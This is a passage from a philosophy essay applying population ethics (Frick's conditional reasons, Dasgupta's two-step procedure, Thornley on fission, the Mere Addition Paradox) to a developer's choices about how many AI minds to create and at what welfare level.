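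On Frick's view, every judgment about value derives from reasons, so value can't add anything to the laboratory's reasons, and the evaluative asymmetry can't be evidence that we have no reason to create happy minds. If Frick had to admit that Rich makes the world better, he would need to explain why the laboratory may ignore this, but the buck-passing view lets him reject that demand. Value has a larger role in Bader's account, where the lack of a reason to build Rich follows from the claim that Rich isn't better than None. But he too has to find the reason against building Bad in something other than value.

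A separate notion of value might still be useful when nobody is choosing. Parfit pointed out that an earthquake that kills thousands is bad, although nobody has acted wrongly. Suppose a finished copy of Rich will run only if a random fault in the power supply switches it on, and nobody can influence whether this happens. We can still ask whether to hope for the fault. Frick's definition covers only outcomes an agent can bring about, though he thinks what we should hope for largely matches what we would have reason to do. He would presumably see no need to hope for the fault on the Rich mind's behalf. A totalist would consider the mind's good life reason enough to hope for it.

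## Designs that create few or many minds

A parent usually decides whether to have one child, but a developer of AI minds could decide to run one copy of a design or a thousand. Frick's Selection Requirement doesn't apply to this decision, because it covers only choices between creating one new individual and creating a different one.

Extending the requirement to groups of equal size seems harmless, at least when everyone in a group has the same welfare. Suppose a developer can run either 1,000 minds at welfare level 95 or 1,000 different minds at 40. We can match each mind in one group with a mind in the other and apply the requirement to each pair. The developer then has a contrastive reason to run the minds at 95 rather than the minds at 40.

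### A loophole for the worse design

Suppose the developer wants to use the worse design. It isn't allowed to run 1,000 minds at 40, but the Selection Requirement doesn't stop it from running 1,001, and neither does the Threshold Requirement, because a life at 40 is worth living. By adding one more life at 40, the developer seems to no longer have a reason not to create the other thousand. Likewise, a laboratory that isn't allowed to build one Modest instead of one Rich could build two Modests.

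The loophole exists only if the developer can't also run 1,001 minds at 95. If it can, running 1,001 at 40 is wrong after all, because the developer could run the same number of minds with all of them better off. Copying software is easy, so developers will often have this option. But better minds might need more memory. If a cluster has room for only 1,000 of the better minds or 1,001 of the worse ones, and the developer has to run a single design, the loophole remains.

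One response is to accept that we can't rank groups of different sizes. In *Lives and well-being*, Dasgupta (1988) argues that non-existence is not a state, so choices about how many people there will be are conceptually different from choices that leave the number fixed. He thinks we shouldn't expect an overall ethical ordering when we choose the size of future generations. That may be right about many cases, but it is hard to believe that one extra mind makes 1,001 lives at 40 impossible to compare with 1,000 at 95.

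Frick makes a similar complaint about Parfit's suggestion that comparisons between populations of different sizes are always imprecise. Music and literature differ in kind, which may explain why we can't precisely compare Bach with Shakespeare, but populations of different sizes don't obviously differ in kind. The suggestion also casts doubt on the judgment that adding a miserable life makes things worse, because that changes the population's size too. Yet Frick's own requirement stops applying if the numbers differ by even one.

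### Three ways to compare groups

To close the loophole, we need a rule for comparing groups of different sizes. One test is a choice between creating one instance at a welfare level of 90 and creating 1,000 instances at 95 each. It would be strange if the developer had to prefer the single mind, since each of the thousand would be better off.

Frick's idea that we should bring the world closer to how we would ideally want it suggests measuring how far each life falls short of an ideal. If we again set the ideal at 100, we can add up the shortfalls or average them. We can also ignore the ideal and add up welfare:

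| Measure | 1 mind at 90 | 1,000 minds at 95 | 1,001 minds at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shortfall | 10 | 5,000 | 60,060 |
| Average shortfall | 10 | 5 | 60 |
| Total welfare | 90 | 95,000 | 40,040 |

Minimising total shortfall closes the loophole but favours the single, worse-off mind, because a thousand small shortfalls add up to more than one larger one. Running no minds is best by this measure, as it was by the earlier measure of regret. The rule also favours one miserable mind over 23 excellent ones, since a mind at −10 has a shortfall of 110, while 23 minds at 95 have a combined shortfall of 115. (Frick discusses a similar objection, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the Sadistic Conclusion, to another family of theories.) The Threshold Requirement could rule out the miserable mind separately. But a mind at 1 passes the threshold, and the rule still favours it over 20 minds at 95, because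 its shortfall is 99 and theirs total 100.

Aaron's measure of unfulfilled potential has the same problem if we add it up across minds. With the curve used earlier for Modest and Rich, the mind at 90 has a misfortune of about 41, and the thousand at 95 have a total of about 38,700. Aaron can deny that running nothing is best, because on his view good things can justify bad ones. But if we apply his test for unjustified lives to whole groups, it favours neither the single mind nor the thousand, who have more welfare but also more misfortune. The test would rule out 1,001 minds at 40, which have less welfare and more misfortune than 1,000 at 95. But it would allow the developer to run 2,376 minds at 40, because their combined welfare of 95,040 is slightly more than the thousand's 95,000.

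Minimising average shortfall favours the thousand minds at 95 over both the single mind and any number of minds at 40. An empty group has no average, so the rule gives no reason for or against running no minds, which is another advantage for a defender of the procreation asymmetry.

With a fixed ideal, however, minimising the average shortfall is the same as maximising average welfare. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, suspects that economists like average utilitarianism because they want people to be well off but don't care how many people there are. He thinks average utilitarianism fails to express this view, since we can raise the average by creating people who are better off than everyone else. A developer that plans to run one mind at 90 would have a reason to add another at 98, which would reduce the average shortfall from 10 to 6. It would also have a reason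 not to add a mind at 70, even though that mind would have a good life and affect nobody else. The rule also handles misery badly, since it ranks 1,000 minds at −49 above one at −50.

Maximising total welfare also favours the thousand minds at 95, but mostly because there are more of them. It also favours 91 minds at 1 over the single mind at 90. If we let this rule rank None, we are back to totalism. If we use it only to compare options that create someone, the developer has no reason to run a first mind, but once it is going to run one, it has a strong reason to run as many as it can. The rule also doesn't fully close the loophole, since it requires the developer to prefer 2,376 minds at 40 to 1,000 at 95.

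### Matching minds one to one

Another approach stays closer to the Selection Requirement. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley explains that "wide" views, which require us to create the better-off person, treat some non-identical people as counterparts. These views first match each person who exists in both outcomes with themselves, then pair the remaining people across outcomes, usually making as many pairs as possible.

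We can match the mind at 90 with one of the thousand at 95, which gives the developer a reason of strength 5 to choose the thousand. The other 999 have no counterparts, so their good lives don't add to the reason. If the alternative to 1,000 minds at 95 is 1,001 at 40, there are a thousand pairs, each with a difference of 55, and the one unmatched mind has no effect. Running a million minds at 40 wouldn't remove the developer's reason to choose the thousand at 95 either.

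This works well when everyone in a group has the same welfare. But suppose the developer has three options, and nobody would exist in more than one of them:

- one mind at 90;
- two minds, at 95 and 1;
- two minds, both at 89.

If we match the best-off minds first, the unequal pair beats the single mind, because 95 is more than 90. The single mind beats the equal pair, because 90 is more than 89. But the equal pair beats the unequal one by 178 to 96, so every option loses to another, as in the case of the patient. We could break the cycle by comparing each group's average welfare, but then we would again have a reason not to add a mind with a fairly good life.

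There may be no rule that avoids every such problem. Thornley cites several impossibility theorems showing that every way of adding up welfare across populations has at least one implausible implication. In a collection from the Institute for Futures Studies, Bykvist responds to these theorems by asking how far a theory satisfies each plausible condition, not only whether it does. On that approach, we might accept the matching rule's problem with unequal groups in order to close the loophole.

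### The Mere Addition Paradox

Frick does have a method for some choices between populations of different sizes. He developed it to solve Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which we can restate with 1,000 minds that already exist and 1,000 more that a developer could create:

| Outcome | Existing 1,000 minds | Additional 1,000 minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | Do not exist |
| A+ | 90 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 70 |

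A+ seems no worse than A, since it only adds good lives. B seems better than A+, since it has higher total and average welfare and is more equal. Yet B seems worse than A, because it makes all the existing minds worse off. If "not worse" means "better or equally good", these three judgments are inconsistent. If we gave up the third, repeating the steps would lead to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Frick keeps all three judgments but restricts them to choices between two options. When all three outcomes are available, he ranks them in two stages, as in Broome's case. B beats A+ if the developer creates the additional minds, and A beats B because the existing minds would lose 20 each in B. So A is best, B is next and A+ is worst.

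This stops the slide towards lives barely worth living, but only because minds that exist in A would be worse off in B. Suppose instead that nobody exists yet, and the developer can run 1,000 minds of one design at 90 or 2,000 of another design at 70. No mind exists in both outcomes, so no mind would be worse off in one than in the other, and the Selection Requirement doesn't apply. The same is true of a choice between 1,000 minds at 90 and a billion at 1, so on Frick's principles the developer may run the billion.

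His method also doesn't settle the choice between creating one mind at 90 and creating 1,000 at 95. To apply it, we would first have to know which group the developer should create if it creates either, which is the question we started with.

### Dasgupta's two-step procedure

In later work, Dasgupta developed a procedure that resembles Frick's. As Broome explains it, how good an outcome is depends on which population is judging it. For a population *J*, the value of an outcome is

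*v*(*J*) = (total welfare of the members of *J*) + *t* × (total welfare of everyone else who exists in the outcome),

where *t* is between 0 and 1. The procedure has two steps:

1. Put options that contain exactly the same people into one class, and keep only the option with the highest total welfare from each class.
2. Let the population making the decision choose among the remaining options by its own values.

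Broome applies this to a couple who could have no child, a child with welfare 2, or the same child with welfare 1. The couple's own welfare would be 1 in every case. The first step rules out having the child with welfare 1. If *t* is 0, the couple give their possible child's welfare no weight in the second step, so they may have the child with welfare 2 or remain childless. If *t* is even slightly above 0, they ought to have the child. Dasgupta accepts a positive *t* because he doesn't share the intuition that creating happy people is neutral.

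In another of Broome's examples, the couple already have a child and are considering a second:

| Option | Parents | First child | Second child |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second child | 4 each | 5 | Does not exist |
| Unequal children | 4 each | 6 | 1 |
| Equal children | 4 each | 4 | 4 |

Broome thinks this might leave the parents in a quandary. For the first child, the unequal option is better than having no second child, which is better than the equal option. But for the two children together, the equal option is better than the unequal one. Dasgupta's procedure does give an answer. The equal option goes through to the second step because its total is 16, against 15 for the unequal one. If the existing family of three then decides with *t* at 0, it prefers having no second child, by 13 to 12. Frick's method gives the same result.

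We have to change the procedure for the developer's choices because different designs produce different individuals. Modest and Rich would be in separate classes, so neither could eliminate the other. We can fix this by putting options into the same class if they contain the same *number* of minds. Then 1,000 minds at 95 eliminate 1,000 at 40. But 1,001 minds at 40 are in a separate class, so that option is not eliminated, and when *t* is 0 it ties with every other remaining option that leaves existing people equally well off. One mind at 90 also ties with 1,000 at 95. If *t* is 0.1, the 1,000 minds score 9,500 and the one mind scores 9, but None scores 0, so the developer has a reason to create someone.

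Basing classes on exact numbers also makes the procedure fragile. Suppose that in the Mere Addition case, B contained one more mind at 70, and the existing minds decided with *t* at 0. B would no longer eliminate A+, which would tie with A in the second step. The procedure would then let the developer create a thousand minds at 40 that could have been at 70. Frick's method does better here, because 2,000 minds exist in both A+ and the enlarged B, and reasons on their behalf still favour B.

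We could loosen the first step to eliminate any option with both a lower total and a lower average than another option. That would eliminate 1,001 minds at 40 and the single mind at 90, but the developer could still run 2,376 minds at 40.

### One miserable mind among a thousand

Larger projects also make it more likely that some lives will go badly. Suppose one in every thousand copies of a design develops a fault that nobody can predict or repair. The developer can run nothing, or run a batch in which 999 minds will be at 95 and one will be at −10. (If it knew which copy would fail, it could simply leave that one out.)

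The Threshold Requirement gives the developer a reason against creating the mind at −10. If the other 999 lives never count in favour of the batch, the developer has no opposing reason, and running the batch is wrong. It would be just as wrong with 999 million good lives instead of 999.

Thornley calls views with this result "very hard". "Hard" views allow us to create good and bad lives together if the good ones are good enough, but not to harm people who exist anyway in order to create good lives. "Soft" views sometimes allow that harm too. All three kinds of view are compatible with the claim that we are never required to create good lives when other things are equal.

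A defender of conditional reasons has a strong motive to avoid the view that good lives can't make up for bad ones. Each copy has a 0.1% chance of being miserable, so on that view there seems to be a reason against running even one copy, and nothing to weigh against it. Human parents take a similar risk, since any child might have a life not worth living. If the prospect of a good life counted for nothing, having children would be wrong unless the parents or someone else benefited enough.

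The natural repair is that good lives can justify creating bad ones without being a reason to create anyone. Aaron and Pummer already say something like this about the good and bad parts of one life. But the mind at −10 gets none of the happiness in the other 999 lives, so it is harder to see why that happiness should justify its misery. The developer could reply that before launch, every copy has the same excellent prospects, with an expected welfare of 94.895. This seems a reasonable defence of running one copy, but it is less convincing for the whole batch, because the developer is then all but certain that someone will be miserable, and nobody exists beforehand who could agree to the gamble.

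If good lives can justify bad ones, we still need to know how many good lives are enough. The rules for comparing groups give no reassuring answer. The batch has an average shortfall of 5.105, so a rule that minimises the average shortfall would require the developer to run the batch instead of a single mind at 90, even though nobody would be miserable if the developer ran the single mind.

### When copies may be one mind or many

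So far we have counted every instance as a separate mind. On that count, the Selection Requirement doesn't apply to the choice between the 1,000 copies at 95 and the copy at 90. If the 1,000 copies were one mind, the choice would be between two individuals, and the requirement would give the developer a reason to choose the copies at 95.

The question is harder when someone copies a mind that is already running. Thornley discusses a human version, based on a case of Parfit's, in which surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would both have all her psychological features, and her stream of consciousness would continue into both. If the surgeons don't divide her brain, she will have a life at welfare level 80. If they do, she will have a stretch of life at 70 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty will then each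 have a stretch at 100.

Views that give special weight to people who exist anyway have to decide whether Lefty and Righty are "extra" people. Thornley argues that each answer causes trouble:

- *Both are extra.* Then only Anna's 80 or 70 counts in the usual way, and we may leave her undivided, or even must. But division seems better for her. If only Lefty survived, she would clearly gain, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make her worse off.
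- *Only one is extra.* The halves of her brain could be exactly alike, so there is no good reason to pick either.
- *Each counts half.* Suppose Anna would have 10 before the operation, and Lefty and Righty 60 each. With half weights the total is 70, so leaving her at 80 comes out ahead. Thornley argues that division is still better for her.
- *Neither is extra.* Then their welfare counts fully, as a benefit to someone who already exists.

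He supports his claim about the half weights by imagining that Lefty would have 90 and Righty 10. Anna would gain if only Lefty existed, and adding Righty can't make her worse off. Giving each of them 60 is a further improvement, because it raises the total and makes them equal.

If neither of the people who result from a division is an extra person, a view that adds up welfare faces what Thornley calls Repugnant Fission, the implication that we could be required to divide people who would have had wonderful lives into many people whose lives are barely worth living. A laboratory would face an equivalent choice if it could either give a running mind 90 more units of welfare or divide it into 1,000 copies with 1 unit each. If the copies are new minds, Frick's theory gives the laboratory no reason to make them and a strong reason not to take 90 units from the original. If they are continuations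 of the original, and we add up their welfare, the laboratory ought to make them.

One could avoid this by averaging welfare over the copies, so that each matters less to the original when there are more of them. In Thornley's counterexample, Lefty alone would have a welfare of −100, but we could instead have Lefty at −180 and Righty at −10. The average improves from −100 to −95, but the second outcome seems much worse for Anna.

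Thornley also gives a more direct argument, which he has some sympathy for but doesn't rely on. Perhaps there is no deep fact about who is identical to whom in such cases, only a decision about how to use words. If so, it would be odd for our obligations to depend on identity, as person-affecting views imply.

Frick can reply that his theory need not depend on strict identity, and could depend instead on whether a copy would continue an existing mind in whatever way matters to that mind. But suppose a developer has a finished design that would give every instance a life at 95. If it starts a thousand instances at once, it creates a thousand new minds, and their good lives are no reason to start them. If it starts one, lets it run for a second and then makes 999 copies, each copy continues a mind that already exists. If division benefits the original, the developer now has a strong reason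 to make the copies, although it had no reason to start the original. With children, it is usually clear whether we are creating someone or helping someone who exists, but here the answer would depend on whether the developer copied the file just before or just after launch.
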